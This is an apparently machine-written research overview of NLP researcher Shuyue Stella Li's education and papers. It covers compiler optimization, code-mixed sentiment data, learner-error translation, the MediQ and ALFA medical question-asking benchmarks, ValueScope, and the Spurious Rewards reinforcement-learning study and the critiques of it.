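# Shuyue Stella Li: education, research and main papers

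## Education and research before the PhD, 2019 to 2023

Shuyue Stella Li is a natural language processing researcher and a PhD student at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering, advised by Yulia Tsvetkov. Li's best-known paper is "Spurious Rewards", a 2025 study in which some language models got better at maths after training that rewarded wrong or even random answers. MediQ (2024) tested whether models ask for missing information before they give a medical answer, and more recent papers study how models adapt to individual people's preferences. Before the PhD, Li worked mainly on machine translation and text that mixes languages, and once on compilers.

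### Language models, training and benchmarks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, it estimates the probability P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) for every token that could follow. To produce text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the prediction again. Most models get further training to follow instructions.

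Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer runs the model over general text and, after each poor prediction, adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the token that came next more likely. This stage is not specific to any task, such as translation or medicine.

Preference training comes later. A person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and the training makes answers like that one more likely. This is useful where nobody can write down a rule for the right answer. For instance, it is easier to judge a doctor's question to a patient by comparing it with another question than by applying a formula.

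Li is a co-author of *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,696 questions about customs in 45 regions of the world. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Five people checked each question. Humans got 92.4% right, while the leading models of the time scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on the hard version. The models did badly on questions with several correct answers, such as which utensils people in China usually use, because they tended to pick only one.

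### Johns Hopkins and a summer of compilers

Li entered Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in 2019 and completed a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics and statistics in 2022, with additional majors in computer science and cognitive science. Li's advisers were Philipp Koehn, who works on machine translation, and the mathematician Ed Scheinerman. Li completed a master's degree in computer science in 2023 under Koehn and Kenton Murray, and was also a research assistant at the university's Center for Language and Speech Processing.

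From 2020 to 2022 Li also worked in the lab of the cognitive scientist Barbara Landau. Landau studies what people know about space, how they acquire language and how the two are related, according to Georgetown University's profile *Barbara Landau*. Li worked on a project that used Lego building to study how spatial thinking develops, and built a machine-learning model that used motion-sensor data to predict movements and analyse stability.

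Li's first publications came from a research internship at Michigan State University in the summer of 2021. Li's supervisor there, Wolfgang Banzhaf, works on genetic programming, a method that evolves solutions to a problem by imitating natural selection. The internship work applied this method to compiler optimization. A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run. LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, speeds up the resulting program with a sequence of "passes", each of which goes through the program and may rewrite parts of it. Experts have put together default sequences, such as -O2 and -O3, that work reasonably well for programs in general. A particular program might run faster with a different sequence, but nobody can try them all, because about 120 passes in sequences of about 80 give some 10¹⁶⁷ possibilities.

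Peeler, Reid and colleagues (2022) searched that space with a tool called Shackleton in *Optimizing LLVM Pass Sequences with Shackleton*. Li was the second-listed author in the conference version. The tool starts with a population of random sequences, compiles the target program with each one and averages the running time over 40 runs. The fastest sequences pass unchanged into the next generation, and other good sequences become parents. Shackleton splices two parents together or changes single passes to get four offspring, then keeps the best two of the six. It also adds a few new random sequences to each generation to preserve variety.

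The main test program looked for a subset of numbers that adds up to a given total. With the best of 16 settings for the evolutionary search, the evolved sequences cut the program's running time by 14.5% compared with -O3. In 480 runs across all the settings, the average improvement over -O2 was 4.8%, and 90% of the runs beat -O2.

Li was first author of the follow-up. *Genetic Improvement in the Shackleton Framework for Optimizing LLVM Pass Sequences* (Li, Peeler and colleagues, 2022) started from -O3 and evolved patches that inserted, deleted or replaced passes. Even with the settings that had done best in the first paper, eight runs on the same program gave a mean improvement of only 3.7% over -O3. The two searches work differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the drop is a reason to doubt that the first paper's 14.5% was typical. Both teams timed programs on a shared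 computing cluster, where other people's jobs affect the timings, and the second paper's list of next steps begins with a better way of measuring time. Both papers appeared at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference (GECCO) in 2022, and the second won a best presentation award.

### Sentences in two languages

Li's master's thesis, *Learning from Gibberish*, is about code-mixing, or switching between languages in one conversation or even one sentence. Speakers of Hindi and English often do this on social media. The thesis focuses on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a post is positive, negative or neutral. Labelled examples are scarce because people mix languages spontaneously and mostly in casual chat.

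The "gibberish" in the title is apparently a technique that Li also used with Murray in *Language Agnostic Code-Mixing Data Augmentation by Predicting Linguistic Patterns* (2022). They made artificial mixed-language sentences from English sentences that already had sentiment labels. They replaced some of the English words either with Hindi translations or with one repeated meaningless placeholder, which needs no dictionary. They assumed that the sentence kept its label in both versions.

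They then trained mBERT, a multilingual language model, on 3,000 real mixed sentences together with the artificial ones. The training ran in five stages, and the number of artificial sentences fell from 30,000 in the first to none in the last. The scores below are weighted F1, which measures classification accuracy from 0 to 1 and accounts for how common each label is.

| Language pair in the test | Real sentences only | Plus English with Hindi words | Plus English with the placeholder |
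|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi–English | 0.551 | 0.586 | 0.585 |
| Spanish–English | 0.496 | 0.505 | 0.506 |
| Malayalam–English | 0.670 | 0.720 | 0.722 |

Li and Murray concluded that the model learns more from the pattern of switching than from the meaning of the foreign words. The placeholder did as well as real Hindi, which is consistent with this. They also argued that the placeholder was the better choice for Spanish and Malayalam. That is harder to accept, because the differences there are 0.001 or 0.002, while repeated runs of the Hindi experiment varied by about 0.011. Some of the gains may also come simply from having thousands more labelled examples, since none of the reported comparisons adds the same English sentences unmixed.

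The method helped most where real data was scarcest. With 100 real Hindi–English sentences, the score rose from 0.306 to 0.474, but with 14,000 it rose only from 0.654 to 0.668. Two years later, Zeng used a large language model to write the artificial sentences in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis* and found a similar limit. The score for Spanish–English rose by 9.32%, but for Malayalam–English the extra data helped only when the starting model was weak.

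### Learning from learners' mistakes

Li and Koehn's translation paper, *Learning from Mistakes* (2023), also uses artificial data, but to make up for a shortage of training text with learners' mistakes. Translation systems learn mostly from text by fluent writers, such as Wikipedia and government documents. English is the most common second language, though, so many of the English sentences that people need to translate contain such mistakes. Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018) had already shown, in *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, that a system translates ungrammatical text better if its training data contains artificial grammatical errors. Li and Koehn wanted artificial errors closer to those learners really make, including clumsy but grammatical phrases.

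Li and Koehn first compared 100 learner sentences by hand with corrections by fluent speakers. Nine out of ten sentences had at least one error, and the average was 2.5 errors per sentence. Awkward phrasing was the most common problem, appearing in 47 sentences, ahead of misused words and typos. They then added errors to clean English sentences to match these statistics. Their programs turned *teeth* into *tooth*, changed articles, prepositions and verb forms, swapped neighbouring letters and joined separate sentences into run-ons. A paraphrasing model produced the awkward phrasing. They left the Spanish translation of each sentence unchanged, so the system learned to translate faulty English into Spanish that expressed what the writer meant.

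Researchers usually score this kind of work with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words, normally one to four words long, a machine translation shares with a human reference translation. It penalizes output that is too short and runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. On 1,501 learner sentences, a system trained on 2 million clean English–Spanish pairs scored 25.4. Adding every kind of artificial error to the training data raised the score to 27.2. Both systems scored 27.4 on corrected versions of the same sentences, so the learners' mistakes lowered the score by 2.0 points for the system trained on clean data and by only 0.2 for the other.

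Part of that gain came from having more training data. The training set with errors contained 9 million sentence pairs, more than four times as many as the clean one. When Li and Koehn cut it to 2 million, the score on learner sentences was 26.4, so the improvement at equal size was 1.0. That is still larger than the gain from any single type of error, the highest of which was 0.5 for typos. The experiment covers one language pair, and the error statistics are based on a sample of 100 sentences.

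### Translation by prompting

By 2023 researchers were also translating with general language models, which had learned mostly from text in a single language and needed only a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the sentence to translate, and a few-shot prompt adds some example sentences with their translations. The examples help a lot, and Tan, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Narrowing the Gap between Zero- and Few-shot Machine Translation by Matching Styles*. Li was the fourth of eight authors, who included Murray and Koehn.

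The team's first clue was that adding five examples to the prompt raised the BLEU score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 much more than its COMET score. On German legal, medical and Koranic texts, BLEU rose from 31.4 to 47.6, while COMET, which is more sensitive to meaning than to exact wording, rose from 82.1 to 84.6. So the translations made without examples mostly had the meaning right but used different words from the reference. The team also found that translations made with examples shared more three-word sequences with those examples, and that their sentence structure was closer to the reference. They described the difference as one of style.

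If the model learns style from the examples, the German half of each example should matter less. The team tested this with a method that needed no translated pairs. The model first translated the sentence without examples. A search program then used that rough translation to find similar English sentences from the same field, and the model translated the sentence again with those English sentences in the prompt and an instruction to follow their style.

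The paper reports that about 70% of the gap to full few-shot prompting was closed, which matches the result for GPT-3.5 translating from English to German. With five examples, its score rose from 27.9 BLEU to 37.4, against 41.4 with full few-shot prompting. From German to English, GPT-3.5 closed 61% of the gap. The smaller Llama 2 model closed only about a quarter of it from English to German. The choice of sentences also mattered a great deal. A single example from the most similar group helped more than ten from the next group down, which suggests that the model was borrowing wording from near matches as well as picking up a general style. Tan and colleagues note that German and English both have plenty of data, and that the result may not carry over to other languages.

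In *PQLM*, another paper from the Hopkins years, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny language model with quantum circuits. They showed that an ordinary computer could use its word representations to classify tweets about as accurately as it could with those of a conventional model of similar size. Li's page in the dblp bibliography also lists work from this period on recognising song lyrics, multilingual translation models and extracting a fetus's heartbeat from electrical recordings.

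### The move to Washington

In September 2023 Li began a PhD at the University of Washington and joined Tsvetkov's research group. On its page, TsvetShop, the group describes its work as being at the intersection of machine learning, computational linguistics and the social sciences. Tsvetkov also draws on economics and political science, according to the Allen School's *NLP for all* (2022). On her University of Washington homepage, she describes the aim as language technology that works across languages and cultures and for more than a few populations.

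The group's 2023 papers include one that traces political bias from pretraining data to the tasks models later perform, one on tracking what characters in a story believe, and one on whether commercial language models cost more to use in some languages than in others. Li's first two projects in the group were about how a model can detect that information is missing from a medical case and about the unspoken rules of conversation in online communities.

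## Models that ask medical questions, and norms in online communities, 2023 to 2025

Most medical benchmarks give a language model the whole case in one paragraph, as medical exam questions usually do, with the symptoms, history and test results. A real patient arrives with a complaint, and the doctor has to ask for the rest. In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) turned exam cases into conversations to test whether models would ask for missing information. They saw an obstacle in training, because developers train models to answer any question, even when the models lack the information they need.

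The alternative combines abstention, where a model decides not to answer yet because it lacks knowledge or confidence, with proactive question-asking, where it asks the user for the missing information before answering. Li and colleagues presented the work in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Tsvetkov and Jonathan Ilgen, a physician at the University of Washington, worked on both this project and its follow-up, ALFA.

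### How MediQ turns a case into a conversation

The team started from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and CRAFT-MD, a set of short case descriptions. Each item has a description of a patient, a question and four possible answers. In the interactive versions, iMedQA and iCraft-MD, the "expert" model gets the question and the answers, but at first only the patient's age, gender and main complaint. A second program plays the patient and has the full description.

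The simulated patient is also a language model, and the team tried three ways of keeping its answers consistent with the patient's record. With a bare prompt, it often replied only "Yes", and in one case it reported starting insulin although the record said the patient took no medication. Stricter instructions helped a little. In the version the team kept, a model first splits the record into separate facts, then selects at most two that answer the question. If none does, it replies that the patient cannot answer. This raised the share of statements that matched the record from 55.9% with the bare prompt to 89.1%. The share that answered the question rose much less, from 75.5% to 79.9%.

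One worked example is a 40-year-old woman who has had trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness for six weeks. The expert model has to choose the best treatment from diazepam, paroxetine, zolpidem and trazodone. It goes through these steps:

1. It reasons about the case without choosing an answer. Here it suspects depression and leans towards paroxetine or trazodone.
2. It rates its confidence. The sample rating is "somewhat confident".
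3. If the rating is below a threshold, it asks one small, specific question, here what time the woman usually goes to bed.
4. The patient program selects the fact that she goes to bed early but cannot fall asleep. Ordinary code adds the question and reply to the conversation, and the model rates its confidence again.
5. Once the rating reaches the threshold, the model picks an answer. In the sample it picks trazodone.

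These are sample outputs for the separate steps, not one continuous conversation, and the authors do not say whether trazodone is correct. The question is weak in any case, because the reply adds almost nothing to the woman's original complaint, though her record also includes that she feels hopeless, has lost 4 kg and has started drinking a glass of wine every night instead of eating dinner.

### What happened when models could ask

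The team tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of these four models. The margins of error are about 1.4 points on iMedQA and 3 to 4 points on iCraft-MD.

| Model and test | Full case | Opening facts, no questions | Told it may ask | Best abstention method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, iMedQA | 84.7 | 58.5 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
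| GPT-3.5, iMedQA | 55.8 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, iCraft-MD | 82.1 | 60.7 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3.5, iCraft-MD | 82.1 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 59.3 |

Removing all but the opening facts lowered accuracy by 26.5%, according to the conference slides by Li and colleagues. Telling the models that they could ask questions lowered it by a further 11.3% on average, relative to answering directly from the opening facts. In most cases the models asked no questions and so had the same information as before. The further drop must therefore come either from the change of prompt or from the minority of cases in which the models did ask.

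The second explanation accounts for at least some of it. GPT-3.5 often repeated questions, especially ones the patient could not answer. When the team removed the repeats and rewrote the conversation as an ordinary paragraph, accuracy on iMedQA rose by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the score without questions. So the replies contained useful information, but the model used it badly when it came as a dialogue. The team attributes this to pretraining text consisting mostly of documents.

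The better remedy was to separate deciding whether to ask from writing the question. The team had the model report its confidence as a yes or no, a probability, or a rating on a five-point scale. They also tried having it give a reason first, and combining several repeated ratings. The best combination was the five-point scale with a reason and three repeats. In the GPT-3.5 experiments on iMedQA, it improved accuracy by 22.3% over just telling the model that it could ask, and closed 51.2% of the accuracy gap between giving the model only the opening facts and giving it the full case.

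That second figure does not hold for every model. Based on the table, the best method closed about 53% of the gap for Llama 3 70B on iCraft-MD but only 9% on iMedQA. The smaller Llama 3 8B still did worse when it asked questions than when it didn't.

Raising the confidence threshold led to more questions and usually better answers. Asking every patient the same number of questions worked less well, and accuracy eventually fell when that number was high. Giving a reason seems to have helped the model mainly in choosing what to ask. In one case it noted that the patient had not mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. The benefit varied by specialty. Accuracy in ophthalmology rose from 18.2% to 45.5%, but the sample may be very small, since 2 and 5 correct answers out of 11 would give the same percentages. In psychiatry and family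 medicine, the conversation sometimes confused the model.

Li also worked on abstention outside medicine, co-writing *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages* (2024) with Shangbin Feng and others. Their method has a model criticize its proposed answer in several related languages, and it improved abstention in low-resource languages by up to 9.2%.

### ALFA: training on better and worse questions

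MediQ mostly improved the decision about when to ask. In *ALFA*, which appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2025, Li and colleagues tried to train models to ask better questions. Li co-led the project with Jimin Mun of Carnegie Mellon University, and they worked with Maarten Sap, Faeze Brahman, Ilgen and Tsvetkov.

Questions are hard to label simply as good or bad, so the team split quality into six attributes. Three apply to questions in general: clarity, focus, and whether the person can answer without specialist knowledge. For instance, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is more focused than "Has anyone in your family been sick?" The other three are medical: whether the question is accurate, whether it helps tell possible diagnoses apart, and whether its wording avoids leading the patient or doctor towards one of them.

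The team collected 17,425 discussion threads with 24,263 follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe health problems and others, some of them doctors, reply. They used 4,463 of the questions for training. For each question and each attribute, a large Llama model wrote a better and a worse version, changing as little else as possible. Together with the original, these made three pairs. A language model then judged each pair, and the team discarded the 13.9% where its judgment did not match the intended ranking. The dataset has about 80,000 pairs.

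Preference training then made the better question in each pair more likely. In the main version, the team trained a separate model for each attribute and averaged the weights of the six. They evaluated the result in two ways. GPT-4o compared its questions with those of the original model, and the team also put it into MediQ as the question-writer, leaving the simulated patient and the part that gives the final answer unchanged. The cases were 302 new multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's o1 wrote from r/AskDocs threads and medical experts checked. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

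| Training | GPT-4o prefers its questions | Correct answers in MediQ |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| Human-written questions | 58.2% | 85.1% |
| Better and worse pairs, no separate attributes | 66.1% | 85.8% |
| ALFA, six attributes | 65.1% | 88.1% |

The paper's headline result is a 56.6% reduction in diagnostic errors, from 27.5% in the first row to 11.9% in the last. The comparison models are the small Llama models that the team started from, though the abstract describes them as state of the art. Training on the human-written questions alone cut errors to 14.9%.

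The evidence for splitting quality into attributes is even weaker. The difference between 85.8% and 88.1% is only seven answers out of 302. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the difference is twelve answers, which is more convincing, but medical experts preferred each version's questions equally often, 59.4% of the time. Some attributes seem to matter more than others. Removing the one about leading wording lowered the smaller model's accuracy the most, from 87.8% to 81.8%.

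Questions that judges preferred did not always lead to more accurate answers. One version of the smaller model, trained with a combined reward for all six attributes, beat the original in 98% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 86% of the experts', but its accuracy in MediQ was 84.4%, lower than the main version's. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the simulated patient's record, which contains only what people on the forum had already asked about. Even a good question gets no useful reply if nobody there had thought of it.

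They also point out that the part that gives the final answer got only 86.75% right with complete information, and they read ALFA's higher scores as a sign of new reasoning ability. The difference is only four cases, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

### Simulated patients and real ones

The same problem limits what either paper can show about medicine. An exam case contains the information a student needs to reach the answer. MediQ's simulated patient never forgets a symptom or gets a date wrong unless the program fails, and it replies in the tidy wording of the record. The model also sees four possible answers, which indicate what to look for. A good score therefore shows that a model can get facts from a cooperative source. The failures probably generalize better, since a model that asks this patient nothing is unlikely to do well with a more difficult one.

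*MediQ* describes itself as a prototype for experiments, not for use with patients, and lists its multiple-choice format as a limitation. The ALFA paper notes that forum posts do not capture how doctors question patients in a clinic. Its expert annotators were all English speakers in the United States, and the researchers screened them with a four-question test because they could not require medical certificates.

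Other researchers have since tried to make the tests more thorough. *ProMed* (2025), which trains models to ask medical questions by reinforcement learning, argues that final accuracy is not enough to judge a consultation. Licensed clinicians also rated the questions for qualities such as medical relevance and clarity. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) presents 1,762 interactive cases built from material that physicians had curated. *MedConsultBench* (2026) argues that many interactive tests cover only part of a consultation or rely on crude measures. It covers the full course of an online consultation and uses real conversations between doctors and patients to score the questions.

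MediQ also doesn't account for differences in cost. Its model may ask for test results, but the benchmark counts only the number of questions, so a blood test counts the same as a question about sleep. Some newer systems learn to take the cost of further inquiry into account, according to *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026).

MediQ's central finding has held up so far. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from April, cites results from other benchmarks in which models missed key evidence, asked questions that yielded little and settled on a diagnosis too early. In October, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) started from the drop in accuracy that MediQ found and gave models a third choice, to defer the case. Results from other benchmarks are not necessarily a new kind of evidence, though. *MedZERO* (2026) points out that interactive medical tests, including MediQ, still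 typically rely on curated data or fixed environments.

### ValueScope: measuring unwritten rules

*ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the unwritten rules of 13 Reddit communities. Like the later ALFA, it used a method of rewriting a text so that only one quality changes. Chan Young Park, Li and Hayoung Jung led the work jointly, and it appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

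It is based on the Return Potential Model, which the social scientist Jackson set out in 1966. The model represents a norm as a curve. The horizontal axis is how much of a behaviour someone shows, such as how formal a comment is, and the vertical axis is how much the group approves. The curve peaks at the level of behaviour the group likes best.

Reddit users' upvotes and downvotes alone do not give this curve, because a formal comment may be popular for coming early or being informative. Some communities also have few examples of certain styles. Most comments in r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience, are sarcastic, so there is little serious writing to compare them with.

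To deal with this, the team had a Llama model rewrite each comment at five levels of one style, for instance from very toxic to very supportive, while keeping the content. Filters removed a third of the rewrites. Small models trained on GPT-4's comparisons of pairs of comments then scored how strongly each version showed the style. Finally, a separate model for each community predicted each version's upvotes minus downvotes, taking into account the post's title and the time.

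The difference in predicted votes between two versions of a comment then gives the effect of style. In the paper's example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted vote from 2 to 5, so the estimated effect of the extra formality is three votes. Nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so all the results that follow depend on the predictions. On pairs of real comments, the vote models picked the more popular one 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

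The team studied politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length in comments from 2019 to 2023. Some results matched the communities' written rules, which gives some support to the method. r/askscience, which bans jokes, favoured serious and supportive comments, and it favoured supportive ones more strongly than its parody community did. In the politics communities, approval was about the same for formal and neutral comments but dropped steeply as comments became more casual. All 13 communities rewarded behaviour they liked more than they punished behaviour they disliked. Communities about gender gave the largest rewards, and political communities gave much smaller ones.

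Park and colleagues also tested whether such curves could predict change. As the theory predicts, norms shifted more where members felt strongly but agreed less. Strength of feeling and agreement together explained 28% of the variation in later change for humour, but only 10% for supportiveness and 9% for length. These measures may help a moderator decide which norms to watch, but they leave most of the change unexplained.

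The most concrete example of change comes from r/wallstreetbets, a forum about risky share trading. In 2021, some members who disliked its culture set up r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new forum's norms became more supportive and less humorous, closer to those of the more conventional r/stocks, while the original forum's norms moved the other way. The same users were more polite, more formal and less jokey in r/stocks than in r/wallstreetbets, but changed their style much less in the spin-off. In both Democratic and Republican forums, the preference for humour and support rose around the 2020 US election and then fell. The timing fits the authors' suggestion that the election caused this, but timing alone cannot rule out other causes.

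The study covers only English comments on Reddit and leaves out moderators, who also shape what members can say. Park and Li also worked together on CulturalBench, where models did worst on questions about North Africa, South America and the Middle East. Li later applied the idea of separate style attributes in PrefPalette to predict preferences, and returned to question-asking in PrefDisco to find out what a particular user wants.

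## The Spurious Rewards study and the dispute over it, 2025 to 2026

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that some models improved at maths even when the rewards were random or wrong, a stranger mismatch between reward and accuracy than the one in ALFA.

Rulin Shao, Li, Rui Xin and Scott Geng contributed equally to the paper. The ten other authors include Tsvetkov, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI and Sewon Min of the University of California, Berkeley. The team released the results in May 2025, posted an expanded version in June and revised it in February 2026. The paper then appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

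### How RLVR and GRPO work

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training makes rewarded answers more likely. The name comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe that Lambert also co-authored. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards.

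Shao and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RLVR algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and GRPO converts each reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

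### Five rewards, from correct to random

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba that was popular in RLVR research because it was already good at maths. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory. The team then ran 300 training steps with each of five rules for giving out rewards.

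| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | it matches the answer key | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect answer | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a virtual coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it puts something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 | 63.2% |

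Most of the gains came within the first 50 training steps, though gains from random rewards took longer. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random eventually gave similar gains of 15 to 20 points.

The team suggested two reasons why rewarding incorrect answers worked. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward may still have favoured reasoning that was mostly sound. An answer also had to be readable to match anything, so the reward partly depended on format. Neither reason explains why random rewards also worked.

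Qwen's general-purpose 7B model also improved when the team rewarded incorrect answers. But OLMo2, a family of models with public training data, gained substantially only from correct rewards, and spurious rewards left most Llama models no better or made them worse. The team also tried two published methods that need little supervision, and both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others.

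The results were also weaker on new questions. The team tested the models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), using 30 difficult questions from each year. On the 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards and 10.2 from random ones. On the 2025 questions, which did not exist when developers trained these models, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which is less than one and a half questions out of 30.

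### Code that nobody runs

To explain the difference between models, Shao and colleagues looked at how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves problems. Before any RLVR, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code. The team calls this code reasoning. In one example, the model is asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It writes a short program, writes out a predicted output of 10.816653826391969, and correctly answers 3√13.

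The model answered 60.9% of problems correctly when it used code and 28.0% when it did not. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with spurious rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers. Problems where it switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of its improvement, averaged over the different rewards. With correct rewards, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

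A simple test did not involve training at all. The team made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Normal prompt | Python opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

Code helps the Qwen models that specialize in maths but hurts the Llama model badly. It also hurts the general Qwen model, which used code in 92.2% of its answers before RLVR and improved under RLVR mainly by switching from code to words.

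Code reasoning is only part of the explanation. When the team gave the format reward only to answers without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving, as expected. But when they did the same with the incorrect-answer reward, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. A reward for avoiding repetition also raised the scores of the Qwen maths models. Shao and colleagues describe code reasoning as a case study of a more general effect, in which RLVR brings out useful habits from pretraining.

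### How a random reward could have a direction

In its talk slides on *Spurious Rewards*, the team explains that the effect of random rewards does not come from code receiving most of the rewards, even though most of Qwen's answers use code. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a reward of 0 acts as a penalty, and code gets as many penalties as rewards. The average advantage of any answer is therefore zero.

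The team's explanation is clipping, a limit that GRPO uses to keep training stable. Training makes eight updates from each batch of answers, and the token probabilities change with each update. GRPO therefore compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. It ignores further pushes upwards if the ratio goes above 1.2 and further pushes downwards if it falls below 0.8, but it always counts pushes back towards the starting value.

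With random rewards, pushes in the two directions cancel out on average as long as the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range, only the pushes back are left. The paper's appendix shows why this affects likely and unlikely tokens differently:

- A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise above 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 to reach the upper limit. No probability can exceed 1, so this never happens. The lower limit is 0.68, and below it clipping pushes the token up. The net effect of clipping on this token can only be upwards.
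- A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. A rise of only 0.004 is enough for clipping to start pushing it back down.

The team argues that, over many updates, the model increasingly favors what it was already likely to write. In Qwen2.5-Math, that includes code, which tends to accompany correct answers. The same bias has no useful behavior to strengthen in a model without such a habit.

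When the team turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores. The average token probability, which had risen with clipping, stayed about level. Individual runs without clipping varied widely, and some still reached high scores. The team also avoided clipping by changing the batch sizes, but this is a weaker test because the model received one-eighth as many updates.

The June 2025 abstract of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision puts clipping first and presents code reasoning as an example of what clipping can amplify.

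Oertell, Zhan and colleagues provided some outside support when they used random rewards to compare training algorithms. Two algorithms without clipping left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance flat, as theory predicts, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. The researchers also tried GRPO on a toy problem with two equally good choices, and it drifted towards whichever choice was more likely at the start, which is the bias Shao and colleagues describe. The mixed results on maths suggest that this bias doesn't reliably improve answers, even in a Qwen model.

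### The starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most of them understated how capable the models were before training. A model that can solve a problem may still be marked wrong because of an unsuitable prompt, poor sampling settings or a grading program that fails to find its final answer. If training mainly fixes such problems, a better test setup could give the same improvement without training.

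The 49.4% baseline depends heavily on the prompt. The June version of *Spurious Rewards* tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts, one of which was a passage of "lorem ipsum", meaningless Latin placeholder text.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Answers a program could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From the Sober evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
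| From the SimpleRL-Zoo study | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Placeholder Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% |

In a June 2025 blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team presented the 19.4-point gain from placeholder text as a separate finding and asked whether it was a feature or a bug. According to the paper, not every meaningless prompt worked. The team also wrote in the post that its results held across several prompts. In the paper, training runs with three of the prompts started at different scores but ended at similar ones. Readable answers are only part of the explanation, since the prompt with the most readable answers did not have the best score.

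This answers the objection that the whole effect depends on one bad prompt, but it doesn't show that the gains are as large as reported. The format reward took the model to 63.2%, the same score the untrained model reached with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. Random rewards took it to 70.8%, only two points above the untrained model's score with the placeholder text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Reasoning or Memorization?* when they removed the chat template, the standard wrapping that marks a user's message. The untrained model did much better without it, and most of the apparent gain from RLVR only brought the model up to that level.

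The two sides disagree less about what the training does. Chandak and colleagues doubt that it teaches new reasoning, and Shao and colleagues think it mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

### Leaked test questions

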